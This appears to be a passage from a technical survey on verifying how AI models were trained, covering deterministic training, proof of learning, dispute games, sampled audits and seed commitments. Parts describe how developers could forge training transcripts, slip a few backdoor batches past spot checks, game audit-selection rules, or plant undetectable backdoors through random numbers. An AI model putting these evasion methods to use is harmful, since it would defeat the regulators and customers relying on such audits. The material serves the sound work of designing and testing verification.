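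In the larger configurations measured, CertiSum added between 11.8 and 60.5 per cent to the time for a step, compared with inexact 4-bit training. It was still at least as fast as BF16 training, and up to 1.24 times as fast. The overhead was higher for small inputs and computer code. A developer who had planned to train in BF16 could therefore switch to 4-bit training with CertiSum and get exact reproduction without slowing training, provided that 4-bit training produces a good enough model.

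### What developers do in late 2026

Most of the demand for exact repetition comes from engineers who need to find bugs. A faulty chip or a programming error can corrupt a run for weeks before anyone notices, and the usual measurements are too noisy to show where the problem started. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, from the University of Michigan and ByteDance, instead propose comparing two runs bit by bit with a system called *OpGuard*. Qiang and colleagues, several of whom also work at ByteDance, write that companies increasingly treat deterministic training as standard practice, and mention using DASH on thousands of GPUs.

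NVIDIA announced deterministic pretraining for Megatron Core, its software for training large models, in October 2026. Rhyner and colleagues list its reported overhead as 2 per cent. The guarantee covers only repeated runs with the same chips and the same layout. In the same month, PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) introduced a tool that keeps each batch of data the same when the number of GPUs changes, but it does not fix the order in which numbers are added.

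The Chinese company DeepSeek went further with its V4 model. Yang and colleagues report that its training software is deterministic from end to end and that its results do not depend on how examples are grouped into batches. DeepSeek replaced the matrix multiplication library cuBLAS with its own, because cuBLAS changes its method with the batch size. It also replaced atomic additions with separate buffers that the GPU adds up in a fixed order, and turned off compiler shortcuts that alter rounding. The new matrix multiplication reportedly matches or beats the usual method in most of the important cases.

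Reinforcement learning has given developers another reason to want calculations that match exactly. Most systems use one program to generate the model's attempts and another to train on them. Both programs calculate the probability of every token, and they should get the same result when the weights are the same. Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026) found in *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* that the typical disagreement on a token was 65 to 96 per cent as large as the change made by one training step. In one of their experiments, a model's accuracy on a mathematics competition fell from 34.3 per cent to 2.2 per cent as training collapsed.

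Forcing both programs to add in the same order prevents this but can reduce training throughput by up to 91 per cent, because the two need different layouts to run fast. Zhu and colleagues' system, Unimatch, instead removes the additions whose results depend on order. Where possible, it has each GPU compute complete results, so there are no partial sums to add. Elsewhere, it converts the partial sums to integers, which give the same total in any order. With Unimatch, the two programs agreed to the last bit despite using different layouts, and a step took between 0.98 and 1.04 times as long as before. The model kept improving over 300 steps.

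With a system like this, a Verifier could recalculate the exact probability of every token in a logged attempt, which would make it harder for the Prover to pass off a forbidden text as the model's own work. The system does not make the whole run repeatable, because if the trainer does not wait for attempts to finish, as with Apertus, timing still decides which version of the weights produces which attempt. vLLM's documentation page *Reproducibility* gives instructions for repeating a reinforcement learning experiment bit for bit, using Megatron's deterministic mode. Users first have to uninstall FlashAttention-3, and the example model has half a billion weights.

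### Open-1B

The most complete demonstration so far is Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights that the company Gensyn trained on 400 billion tokens. Gensyn published the data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps, a hash for every step and a program for checking any step on ordinary hardware. Gensyn is building a market in which strangers rent computing power to each other, so it has a commercial interest in work that buyers can check. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) wanted an exact check that would catch even the few extra examples needed for a backdoor.

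#### Removing the disorder

Gensyn's library RepOps performs every operation the same way on ordinary processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs. It adds in one fixed order. It never merges a multiplication and an addition into a single instruction, because the merged version rounds once instead of twice. Apple's GPUs treat numbers very close to zero as zero, so RepOps does the same on the other hardware. Some systems divide and others multiply by the reciprocal, which can change the last digit, so RepOps always multiplies by the reciprocal.

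The developers chose a random number generator that computes each value directly from the seed and the value's position in the sequence, so the result does not depend on which chip computes it or when. They did not use dropout.

The seed and the lists of documents determine the training data, which form one sequence of numbered windows of text. With R GPUs, window m goes to the GPU whose number is the remainder when m is divided by R. Changing R changes which GPU loads a window but not the order of the windows.

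That leaves communication. Open-1B ran on 48 H100 GPUs in six machines. Within each machine, the software adds the gradients of the eight GPUs in ascending order. It then combines the six machines in pairs:

((0 + 1) + (2 + 3)) + (4 + 5)

#### Replaying a step

To check a step, an auditor loads the weights and optimiser state from just before it, then repeats each GPU's work in turn. For most of the run, each GPU processed six small batches of four sequences per step. The auditor's machine computes the gradients for GPU 0's six batches, then GPU 1's, and so on up to GPU 47, combining them in the same order as the cluster did. It needs to keep only a few partial sums at a time and can store those it is not using on disk. After the last GPU's batches, it applies the optimiser and compares the hash of the result with the published one.

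Technical problems interrupted the run six times. Each time, the developers went back to the latest checkpoint and repeated some steps. They used the hashes to confirm that the repeated steps matched the originals.

A single computer cannot realistically check all 80,957 steps, so Donaghy and colleagues propose that many independent auditors share the work. They do not say how many, but their figures allow an estimate. Checkpoints exist only for every hundredth step, and checking a step in between means starting from the checkpoint before it. Each auditor could therefore take the stretch between two checkpoints, and there are about 810 of these. At the speed Gensyn measured, one H100 would take about 15 minutes for a typical step and almost two and a half years for the whole run. If 810 people with one H100 each took one stretch, they could all finish in about two days, with the stretches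 near the end taking longest because they used larger batches. People with laptops would need much longer.

The auditors do have to cover every step, because if the Prover slipped extra data into an unchecked step, all the later steps would still replay perfectly. Donaghy and colleagues write that a single final hash proves the model's history, but this is true only once somebody has replayed every stretch. An auditor could also lie, but anyone else can expose the lie by repeating the same stretch, because honest results never differ.

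#### The cost

The table gives the training speed in tokens per second.

| GPUs | Ordinary PyTorch | Open-1B without hashes | Open-1B with hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 288,000 | 42,100 | 40,000 |
| 16 | 534,000 | 82,700 | 74,900 |
| 32 | 923,000 | 159,700 | 132,700 |
| 48 | 1,136,000 | 217,500 | 169,400 |

On all 48 GPUs, Open-1B's software was 5.2 times slower than ordinary PyTorch, or 6.7 times slower when it also computed hashes at every step, as it did in the real run. That run took 29.5 days, and would have taken about four at PyTorch's speed. The gap narrows as the number of GPUs grows, partly because a slow network limited PyTorch's speed, so the gap might be wider on a better cluster. Donaghy and colleagues expect to eliminate most of the slowdown from hashing by computing the hashes on the GPUs.

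The slowdown would have been greater if the developers had not used 8-bit integers for most of the multiplications. Using them made the model's loss drift about 0.2 away from that of an otherwise similar BF16 model, on a final loss of roughly 2.6. Because training was so slow, Open-1B was trained on only a tenth as many tokens as Ai2's comparable OLMo 2 1B, and it averaged 25.4 on a set of standard tests against OLMo's 31.9.

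#### Larger models

It is unclear how well this approach would work for a model a thousand times bigger. Adding up gradients in a fixed order took 1.13 times as long as NVIDIA's standard method between two machines, and 3.54 times as long between six. Some of that increase was because six is not a power of two, but the largest clusters have thousands of machines. Those clusters also split individual matrices and layers between chips, which Open-1B did not need to do. Rhyner and colleagues add that Gensyn has not reported a replay on a different number of GPUs with the original sums regrouped, so the claim that the run can change size without changing its results has not yet been demonstrated.

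Larger models are also harder to audit. A trillion-weight model with the 14 TB checkpoints estimated earlier would not fit on a home computer, and a single step would take far longer. Open-1B was only pretrained, so it offers no test of reinforcement learning. RepOps is proprietary, and an auditor who distrusts Gensyn would want to inspect it closely or write a replacement. Gensyn could recruit the public as auditors only because it was willing to publish everything.

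### How much noise is left

Shavit's description of weights as "nearly-deterministic" still fits most existing models. If a developer trained without a deterministic mode, nobody can recover the exact order of the additions, so a Verifier has to accept some tolerance.

Hardware noise in new pretraining runs is now largely optional. Removing it on a fixed set of chips adds an overhead of perhaps 2 per cent. A regulator could therefore require deterministic training and keep a few GPUs of the same type to check it. Those GPUs would have to imitate the original layout one chip at a time, as Open-1B's auditors do, but the comparison could then be exact, leaving no tolerance for a cheat to exploit. Software that does this for the largest models does not yet seem to be publicly available.

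Rival states may not have access to each other's chips, or may not trust them. In that case they would need bitwise reproducible training, which has so far been achieved only for 200 steps on four GPUs, at a modest cost, and for a complete small model, at five to seven times the normal cost. Reinforcement learning would still require a log even if the arithmetic were exactly reproducible.

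## Checking a transcript by rerunning parts of it

A Verifier can test a training transcript by rerunning a few segments from one checkpoint to the next and comparing the results with the recorded checkpoints. The hard parts are deciding how close a match to require, how many segments to test, and what to do about Provers who prepare for the test.

### Proof of learning

The procedure that Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 works like this:

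1. During training, the Prover saves a checkpoint every k steps and records the settings and the examples in each batch. The record also contains hashes of the data.
2. The Prover encrypts the record for the Verifier, signs it and publishes it with a date, so that nobody else can copy it and claim to have trained the model first.
3. The Verifier examines the starting weights. If the Prover says they were random, a statistical test compares them with the distribution they supposedly came from. If they came from an older model, that model needs a proof of its own.
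4. The Verifier chooses some segments, loads the checkpoint at the start of each, and repeats the k steps on the recorded data.
5. The Verifier measures the distance between the resulting weights and the recorded ones, and rejects the transcript if it exceeds a tolerance.

The Prover can keep the data private until the Verifier asks for particular batches, since the hashes would expose a substitution.

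To measure the distance between two sets of weights, the Verifier subtracts one from the other, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. Jia and colleagues expressed this distance as a percentage of the typical distance between two models trained separately from different random weights. They then repeated the training of a small image classifier with the same data, order and starting weights. The distance from the original was about 0.1 per cent when they repeated one step at a time, but about 95 per cent when they repeated all 78,000 steps without a restart. Hardware noise had moved the rerun almost as far from the original as a separately trained model would be. The Verifier therefore restarts from a recorded checkpoint for every segment. One checkpoint per pass through the dataset was often enough to keep the distance well below 100 per cent, and many developers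 already save that many.

Choi and colleagues use a version of the test that divides by how far the segment itself moved the weights:

r = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)

Here Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ are the recorded checkpoints at the start and end of the segment, and Ŵᵢ is where the Verifier's rerun ended. The Verifier accepts the segment if r is below the tolerance. For example, if the recorded segment and the rerun both moved the weights a distance of 10 and ended 0.02 apart, r is 0.002. If the Prover had made up the second checkpoint, the rerun would probably move the weights in an unrelated direction. In a space with millions of dimensions, unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so the endpoints would be about 14 apart and r would be about 1.4.

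### Setting the tolerance

A tolerance tight enough to stop cheats may also reject honest Provers. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) put this in mathematical terms in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. The share of honest steps that the Verifier wants to accept sets a minimum tolerance, and the share of forged steps that it is willing to let through sets a maximum. If the maximum is below the minimum, no tolerance meets both requirements. Finding these limits requires a good model of how noise behaves during training, which Fang and colleagues did not have.

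The noise also depends on the equipment. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* reports measurements on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Repeating a step on the same model of GPU changed the weights by about 10⁻⁸, and switching between an RTX 4090 and an older V100 changed them by about 10⁻⁷. Deterministic mode removed the difference between runs on the same model of GPU but raised the difference between the RTX 4090 and the V100 to 10⁻⁶. A Verifier who owned only the newer GPU and set the tolerance from its own reruns would therefore reject an honest Prover who had used the older one. Training in 16-bit formats could make the noise up to a thousand times larger.

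False alarms also add up. If an honest segment fails one time in a thousand, and the Verifier tests 300 segments, the chance of at least one failure is about 26 per cent:

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26

A Verifier in this position can't treat every failure as proof of cheating, so it would have to rerun the suspicious segment on other hardware or ask for an explanation.

### How many checks are enough

Even a perfect test catches only the cheating it is applied to. Suppose that a run has N steps, of which f are false, and that the Verifier checks n steps at random. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *REPLAYAUDIT*, give the exact chance of catching at least one, which for large runs is close to

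P ≈ 1 − (1 − f/N)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of the steps in a 100,000-step run are false, each random check has a 99 per cent chance of missing them. The chance that 300 checks all miss is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The Verifier therefore catches the Prover about 95 per cent of the time while checking only 0.3 per cent of the run.

If only 10 steps are false, the same 300 checks succeed about 3 per cent of the time. To get back to 95 per cent, the Verifier has to make it unlikely that all ten steps escape:

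(1 − n/100,000)¹⁰ = 0.05

This gives n ≈ 26,000, or about a quarter of the run. If a single step is false, the Verifier needs 95,000 checks.

In practice the Verifier reruns segments, not single steps. The hypothetical trillion-weight model described earlier had 750 checkpoints. If the Prover cheated in ten segments, the Verifier would have to rerun about 190 segments for a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of the ten, again about a quarter of the training. For a frontier model, that could cost more than most regulators' budgets.

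Random checks are likely to catch a Prover who skipped a substantial part of the training or made up most of the transcript, but unlikely to catch one who slipped in a few batches to plant a backdoor. Penalties help only up to a point, because at a 3 per cent chance of detection, a fine has to be more than thirty times what the Prover gains by cheating to make cheating unprofitable.

One way to improve these odds is to check the segments where cheating is most likely. Jia and colleagues had the Verifier check those in which the weights moved furthest, reasoning that honest training moves in small steps and that a forger who joins unrelated checkpoints leaves large jumps. But a Prover who knows the rule can prepare for it. When Fang and colleagues tested a rule that checked the five largest updates in every pass through the data, the rule always picked segments of their forged transcripts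 that would pass. They point out that checking part of a transcript is as good as checking all of it only if any false step guarantees a false step in the checked part. Nobody knows how to find such a part. The usual remedy is for the Prover to commit to the transcript before the random numbers that pick the segments are drawn.

### Forged transcripts

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a proof of learning would take at least as much work as training the model. Within months, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, reported that they could produce a valid-looking proof with much less work. The forgeries published since then exploit the Prover's freedom to choose the starting weights, its freedom to choose the data and their order, or the mismatch that the tolerance allows.

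The starting weights are a problem because the Verifier can test only whether they look random. Jia and colleagues' statistical test is fairly sensitive. It detected that weights were no longer random after about seven training steps for one image classifier and after a single step for another. But an enormous number of weight settings would pass, and a Prover can pick a convenient one. Choi and colleagues conclude that such tests are too loose to rule this out. They propose deriving the starting weights from a seed that the Prover commits to in advance.

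If the Prover can choose the data after the fact, it can look for data that seem to explain the checkpoints it wants to present. Zhang and colleagues tried this with artificially altered examples. Fang and colleagues could not get one of Zhang's two main methods to work and note that Zhang and colleagues had not tested it. The other worked only if the Prover, rather than the Verifier, chose the spacing between checkpoints. In one experiment, the resulting tolerance let the weights differ by 10 per cent of the yardstick. Shorter segments and a tighter tolerance defeated this second method.

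*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* describes a more basic difficulty, called data forging. With large enough batches drawn from the same source, two datasets that share no examples can account for the same checkpoints to within any tolerance above zero. A developer asked to delete someone's data could therefore edit the log and leave the model unchanged.

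Fang and colleagues exploited the fixed tolerance that Jia and colleagues had used for the whole run, even though the size of an honest step changes during training. Their forgeries passed this test on two image classifiers even when the Verifier reran every segment, and took a small fraction of the computation that Zhang and colleagues' method needed. As a defence, they proposed making the tolerance proportional to the size of the update. This stopped every attack known at the time in their experiments, but they could not prove that it would stop future ones. The ratio r above has the same purpose.

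A thief who has stolen the finished weights might also try to find a genuine training run that ends at those weights and takes less computation than the original. Fang and colleagues could neither find a method for doing this nor rule one out. They showed that nobody is likely to arrive at the same weights by accident. When they trained the same classifier many times and changed only the random choices, the resulting models were further from each other than from a network with all its weights set to zero.

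### How hard forging is in practice

Later work suggests that forging the data is harder than the first results implied. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* describes tests of the published methods on four networks with 1,601 to 5.7 million weights. The earlier studies had shown that forged batches produced nearly the right weights, but had not compared the remaining error with hardware noise. When the forger had to replace a whole batch, the error was at least 10,000 times as large as the noise in 32-bit training and in one 16-bit format, and about 100 times as large in BF16. A Verifier who had measured the noise properly would have caught all of these forgeries.

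The exception was replacing one example in a batch of a hundred or more. One example has little influence on the average, so the error was sometimes close to the noise in BF16. The error also varied a great deal over a run. To remove an example, a forger has to replace it every time the model saw it, and some of those replacements will be harder to hide than others. But large language models see many documents only once and use much larger batches, so a developer may find it easier to hide a single medical record than these experiments suggest.

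*The Measure of Deception* offers another possible defence. Usable substitutes are so rare in the models it analyses that a forger would have to use unusual data, which statistical tests on the recorded batches might detect. Nobody seems to have tried such tests on a forged transcript for a large language model.

The most effective response to forgery is to remove the error tolerance. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* recounts an argument by Baluta and colleagues that a Verifier with the original seeds, software and hardware should accept no error, and that no existing attack can produce an exact forgery. The 2024 paper considers this rule too strict for everyday use because the original hardware is often unavailable. Deterministic training now adds little overhead, so the rule has become more practical. Exact forgeries may still exist in theory. For simple networks,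 there can be infinitely many batches with exactly the right gradient, but almost all of them contain impossible examples, such as images with fractional or negative pixel values. The paper conjectures that finding a usable batch may be computationally infeasible even for very simple models.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still lists a proof of learning that withstands deliberate attacks as a goal for future research. Exact replay would meet much of that goal, but it does not address how the starting weights were chosen or how to find a few false steps among many thousands.

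### Finding the first disputed step

Both the tolerance and the sampling problem go away if someone else repeats the whole run and gets exactly the same bits. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a scheme in which an auditor trains the model again from the same specification, but only if the client suspects something. The scheme is "optimistic" because the client normally accepts the model without any check.

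The trainer and auditor each hash their checkpoints and combine the hashes in a Merkle tree. If the top hashes match, all the checkpoints match and the dispute is over. If not, the two parties compare the hashes for the first half of the run. If those match, the first difference is in the second half; otherwise it is in the first. They keep halving the range until they find two neighbouring checkpoints where they agree on the first but not the second. With 100,000 checkpoints, this takes about 17 rounds. A judge with little computing power can then rerun that one segment and see who is lying. A trainer who refuses to answer loses the dispute by default.

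The auditor may use a different GPU from the trainer, which can produce slightly different results. To handle this, Srivastava and colleagues have the trainer compute in a 64-bit format and round to 32 bits after every layer. Rounding removes most of the differences, but two nearly equal values can still round in different directions. When rounding to whole numbers, for example, 2.49999 becomes 2 and 2.50001 becomes 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded values close to such a boundary, and the auditor copies those decisions.

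This method produced identical weights on three types of NVIDIA GPU, both when training an image classifier with 23 million weights and when fine-tuning GPT-2 to write like Shakespeare. It made training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The auditor needed only about 20 to 25 corrections per step, but the trainer could not predict which ones, so the log had to cover tens or hundreds of millions of values. For GPT-2, the compressed log took up about 20 MB per step, compared with 2.78 GB for saving the model after every step.

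That is a large saving, but the log grows with the amount of text, and each of those steps covered only 512 tokens. At the same rate, Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run of 8.8 billion tokens would have produced a log of roughly 340 TB. The reproducible arithmetic described in the previous section makes such logs unnecessary.

A dishonest trainer could also falsify the log, since the auditor follows it. Srivastava and colleagues think the danger is small. The auditor copies a decision only when its own result is close to the rounding boundary, so the trainer can choose only among models that differ by a few tiny roundings. They found that these models differ much less than models trained on the same data in a different order, but they have not ruled out a harmful choice.

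*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a related dispute game. Most of its authors work at Gensyn, the company that later trained Open-1B. The client gives the same job to two or more providers and compares the results. If they differ, a referee, who may be the client, first finds the training step where the results diverged. Each provider sends the hashes of, say, 20 checkpoints at once, which for so few hashes is faster than comparing them one by one in a binary search. The providers then rerun the disputed interval, save 20 checkpoints within it, and continue until a single step remains. With 20 checkpoints per round, they repeat less than 6 per cent of the training in total. Using 100 reduces this to about 1 per cent, but raises the storage needed for a model with 8 billion weights from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.

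The referee could rerun the disputed step, but for a large model even that requires a powerful machine. Arun and colleagues therefore break the step into individual operations, such as one matrix multiplication. The providers hash the inputs and outputs of every operation, and the referee looks for the first one where the inputs match but the outputs differ. Rerunning that operation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. Honest providers use Gensyn's RepOps library so that their results match bit for bit. In early tests on a single GPU, RepOps slowed the training of a language model with about a billion weights by around 60 per cent, much less than the slowdown of the Open-1B cluster.

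A dispute game can expose one false step among millions, which random checks almost never do, but it requires someone honest to do at least one complete extra training run. If two providers collude or are run by the same person, they will report the same false result and no dispute will arise. The method suits a client who can hire competing providers. A government inspecting a frontier developer would need a second organisation with a comparable cluster and access to the developer's data. In a treaty between rival states, neither side is likely to allow that.

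### Spot checks in 2026

Three systems from 2026 return to checking samples. All are meant for customers who pay someone else to fine-tune a model, that is, to train an existing model further on the customer's own data.

The committee in *OVIG* reruns randomly chosen intervals of training after the provider has committed to its record. It compares gradients rather than weights, because some operations between the gradient and the final update, such as limiting the gradient's size, can hide a deviation. Before the job begins, somebody runs the same training on different GPUs to learn how much gradients vary between honest runs. These runs produce a profile of small, medium and large differences, because a single average distance could hide a large change to a few weights. Under fixed training settings, fewer than 0.5 per cent of honest results failed the check. When the developers reused the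 profile with other datasets, GPUs and settings, the failure rate for honest results averaged 0.055 per cent and reached 1.1 per cent in the worst case.

The tests covered skipped data, outdated gradients, lower precision, altered data, and an attacker who knew the method's limits and tried to change the model's behaviour without exceeding them. None of these attacks succeeded against the method, but the attacker who knew the limits got past proof of learning and two other methods in at least one test each. The provider has to keep evidence only at the ends of the intervals. With intervals of 2,000 steps, this cut storage by a factor of 1,996 compared with keeping evidence for every step, and the whole system added 14.3 per cent to the computation. These results depend on an honest majority in the committee and an honest measurement of the noise. The protocol does not cover direct tampering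 with the optimiser state.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system for customers who are not allowed to see the model's weights. Companies such as OpenAI fine-tune their models on a customer's data but let the customer use the result only over the internet. AFTUNE runs its checks on the provider's premises inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. Enclaves have too little memory for a large model, so AFTUNE divides the run into blocks by layers as well as by steps. For example, a block might cover four layers over three steps. The provider saves and hashes the numbers that pass between neighbouring blocks, and the weights and optimiser state at the start and end of each block.

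Afterwards the customer picks blocks at random. The enclave checks that the saved numbers match their hashes, recomputes the block and reports only whether the result is within the tolerance. Since neighbouring blocks share a border, a false value must show up as an error in at least one block. Smaller blocks need less memory and give the customer more places to catch a provider who cheated throughout the run, but they require hashing and storing more data. Fine-tuning itself runs at nearly full speed on ordinary GPUs. The customer still has to trust the maker of the enclave, and Jin and colleagues leave attacks on the hardware out of their analysis.

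REPLAYAUDIT revives the idea of looking where cheating seems likely. For every step, the provider records the loss and the size of the update, and seals the whole record before anyone draws the random numbers for the audit. The auditor then ranks the steps by how unusual these values are and samples some from the most unusual steps and the rest from all the others, so a provider cannot be sure that an ordinary-looking step will go unchecked. The reported values only guide the choice of steps. To decide whether a step is genuine, the auditor reruns it from the nearest earlier checkpoint and expects an exact match. Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 steps of fine-tuning bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion weights.

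The ranking detects some kinds of cheating better than others. In runs of 200 steps on a 7-billion-weight model, the group of unusual steps contained 9 of 15 steps with a false learning rate, but only 1 of 15 steps in which the provider had skipped the update. In two tests with false learning rates, an audit with a 90 per cent chance of picking a false step took 49 and 67 per cent less time with the ranking than with purely random choice. In a test where the ranking missed the skipped updates, the audit took 38 per cent longer than with random choice. Xia and colleagues used their knowledge of which steps were false to set the size of each sample. A real auditor would not know this and might save less time.

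The table compares the schemes. The figures come from different models and tasks, so small differences between them mean little.

| Scheme | Computing cost | Storage | Whom or what the Verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of learning (Jia and colleagues) | Rerunning the chosen segments | Often no more than ordinary checkpoints | A tolerance that fits the Prover's hardware |
| Optimistic verification (Srivastava and colleagues) | A full second run if challenged; training 1.2 to 1.4 times as long | About 20 MB of rounding log per small GPT-2 step | At least one honest auditor |
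| Verde (Arun and colleagues) | At least one extra full run; about 60% slower arithmetic; 1 to 6% more in a dispute | Hundreds of gigabytes to a few terabytes for 8 billion weights | At least one honest provider |
| *OVIG* | 14.3% more than unchecked training | 1,996 times less than evidence for every step | Most of the committee, and the noise measurement |
| AFTUNE (Jin and colleagues) | Modest overhead in training, plus rerunning the chosen blocks | Values at the borders of every block | The enclave hardware |
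| REPLAYAUDIT (Xia and colleagues) | Audits 67% shorter to 38% longer than with random choice | Regular checkpoints and a hash for every step | An auditor who may see weights and data |

The schemes that need the least computation still check only a sample of training steps, so a provider who tampers with one or two steps has a good chance of going undetected. The customer can check the training against a known plan, because they supply the data and settings and know which model the training should start from. A regulator who receives a developer's transcript after the run has no independent plan to compare it with.

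## Committing to the seed and finding traces of the data

Choi and colleagues designed proof of training data for a regulator in this position. Their Verifier receives the whole transcript after the run and suspects that the Prover would use as much computing on a forgery as on the training itself. Replaying enough segments to catch such a Prover takes a lot of computing, so the protocol adds two defences that take less. Before training, the Prover derives the random seed from the dataset by a fixed rule, which makes it hard to find a second training history that produces the same model. Afterwards, the Verifier tests every segment for statistical traces of the data declared for it, and replays only the suspicious segments and a few random ones.

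### Deriving the seed from the data

Under the rule, the Prover hashes every item in the dataset, writes the hashes one after another, appends a short number of its own choice, and hashes the result:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

H is a public hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the items, r is the Prover's 32-bit number, and ∘ means "followed by". The number r lets a developer run several experiments on the same dataset. Public generators then expand the seed s into the initial weights and the order of the data. A Verifier can recompute the seed from the hashes without seeing the items.

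This example uses a dataset of five sentences, A to E, and treats their hashes as two-digit numbers. The table shows, with invented figures, what happens when the Prover changes one comma in sentence B.

| | Original dataset | One comma changed in B |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of A to E | 41, 07, 88, 23, 65 | 41, 92, 88, 23, 65 |
| Seed | 7302 | 1946 |
| Training order | D, A, E, C, B | B, E, A, D, C |
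| First two initial weights | 0.31, −1.20 | −0.77, 0.05 |

Only one of the five hashes changes, but the seed depends on all of them, so everything derived from the seed changes too. Five sentences have only 120 possible orders, so a Prover could keep changing commas until the old order came up again. This would be infeasible with a million documents, because the number of possible orders has more than five million digits.

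The rule blocks the data forging described in the previous section. Substituting any data now gives the run a different starting point and a different data order, so the old checkpoints no longer match it. The forger cannot tailor the substitutes to the new run, because their effect depends on weights that do not exist until the forger has chosen the data. Choi and colleagues note that a forger might get around this by inventing artificial examples that push almost any set of weights in a chosen direction, but they know of no way to make such examples.

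An honest run on different data might also end at the same weights. This can happen in very simple models such as linear regression, which has a single best solution that training finds from any starting point. Choi and colleagues argue that large neural networks are different because the hidden units, which do the calculations inside each layer, are interchangeable. Swapping two units along with their connections changes the list of weights but not what the model does. A layer of 1,000 units has 1,000! equivalent arrangements, a number with 2,568 digits. Rearranging the starting point rearranges the result in the same way, and a random starting point is equally likely to be in any arrangement, so the chance of ending at one particular arrangement is negligible. Choi and colleagues present this as an informal argument, and it assumes that the arrangements lie far apart, which they have not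 proved.

Developers who add data in stages, as the Apertus team did, can compute a new seed for each stage, as long as each stage's dataset is too large for anyone to try every ordering.

### Why the random numbers matter

The seed rule also means that the Prover cannot simply pick the random numbers it wants. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a loan-approval program. A dishonest company could use exactly the data and training method the bank prescribed and still plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers. Anyone who knew the secret could then get a loan approved by making tiny changes to the application.

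Goldwasser and colleagues proved, for two simple kinds of model and under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no practical test can distinguish a model with such a backdoor from a clean one, even if the tester has the weights, the training data and the random numbers. Replaying the training would not reveal the backdoor, because the replay would reproduce it. Whether large language models can have undetectable backdoors of this kind is an open question.

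They suggest three remedies. The Verifier can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that it drew them properly, or several servers can generate them jointly, which works as long as at least one server is honest. Choi and colleagues' rule resembles the second remedy. It leaves the Prover some freedom, since the Prover can choose among about four billion values of r and make trivial edits to the data, then keep the seed it likes best. A Verifier could prevent this by contributing its own random number after the Prover commits to the dataset.

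Certified randomness prevents only one kind of tampering. Goldwasser and colleagues had in mind a customer who specifies the training method and rents the computing power, and they consider the problem considerably harder when the trainer also provides the expertise. A frontier developer designs its own models and training methods, so a regulator would always face the harder problem.

### Testing for recently seen data

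The seed rule does not show that the Prover used the declared data. A Prover could compute the seed for a harmless dataset, start from the prescribed weights, and then train on something else. To catch this, Choi and colleagues use the fact that a model temporarily fits the data it has just seen better than fresh data of the same kind. They define a memorisation score for a document d at checkpoint W:

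M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out data) − (loss on d)

The held-out data are documents that the Prover sets aside and does not train on. A positive score means that the model predicts d better than a typical held-out document. Some texts are naturally easy to predict, so the more useful figure is the jump in the score from one checkpoint to the next:

ΔM(d, i) = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the average held-out loss is 3.20 at both checkpoints, while the loss on one document falls from 3.25 to 3.10. The document's score rises from −0.05 to 0.10, a jump of 0.15. Documents the Prover trained on between the two checkpoints should usually have larger jumps than documents from other parts of the run.

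The held-out documents must be chosen at random for the comparison to be fair. If the Prover held out only difficult documents, everything else would look memorised. The protocol therefore holds out the last documents in the seed-determined order. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Zhang and others, who argue that nobody can prove a model was trained on a particular text unless someone made this kind of random choice before training.

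To check the recorded order, the Verifier samples documents from a segment and counts how many have a jump above the median for the whole training set. If the record were wrong, about half would. A count of 560 out of 1,000 would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. The test can show that a document belongs to a segment but not where it falls within that segment, so the Prover needs to save at least two checkpoints per pass through the data.

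### Estimating how much data the Prover skipped

A Prover might train on only part of what it declares, for example to save money or to leave out safety data that a regulator requires. The Verifier can put an upper limit on the skipped share:

1. It ranks the held-out documents by their jumps and marks the bottom tenth.
2. It counts how many of the segment's declared documents have jumps that small.

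Documents that the model trained on will rarely fall below the mark. Skipped documents are like held-out ones, so about a tenth of them will. If the Prover skipped a share κ of the segment, then at least κ × 10 per cent of its documents should fall below the mark. Turning this around gives

κ ≤ F(segment) / F(held-out)

where F is the share of documents below the mark. If 2 per cent of the segment's documents fall below it, the Prover skipped at most about 20 per cent. A high limit is not proof of cheating, because the model may simply have memorised the data weakly, but it gives the Verifier a reason to replay the segment.

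### The protocol and its cost

Put together, the Verifier's work looks like this:

1. Recompute the seed and confirm that it gives the recorded initial weights and data order. Confirm that the last checkpoint is the model in question.
2. Sample about 1 per cent of the documents in every segment, test whether they belong there, and estimate how many the Prover skipped.
3. Look for sudden changes in the held-out loss and for segments in which the weights moved unusually far.
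4. Replay every segment that fails one of these tests, plus some chosen at random.

The random replays are necessary because a Prover who added secret data to every segment would leave none that stood out.

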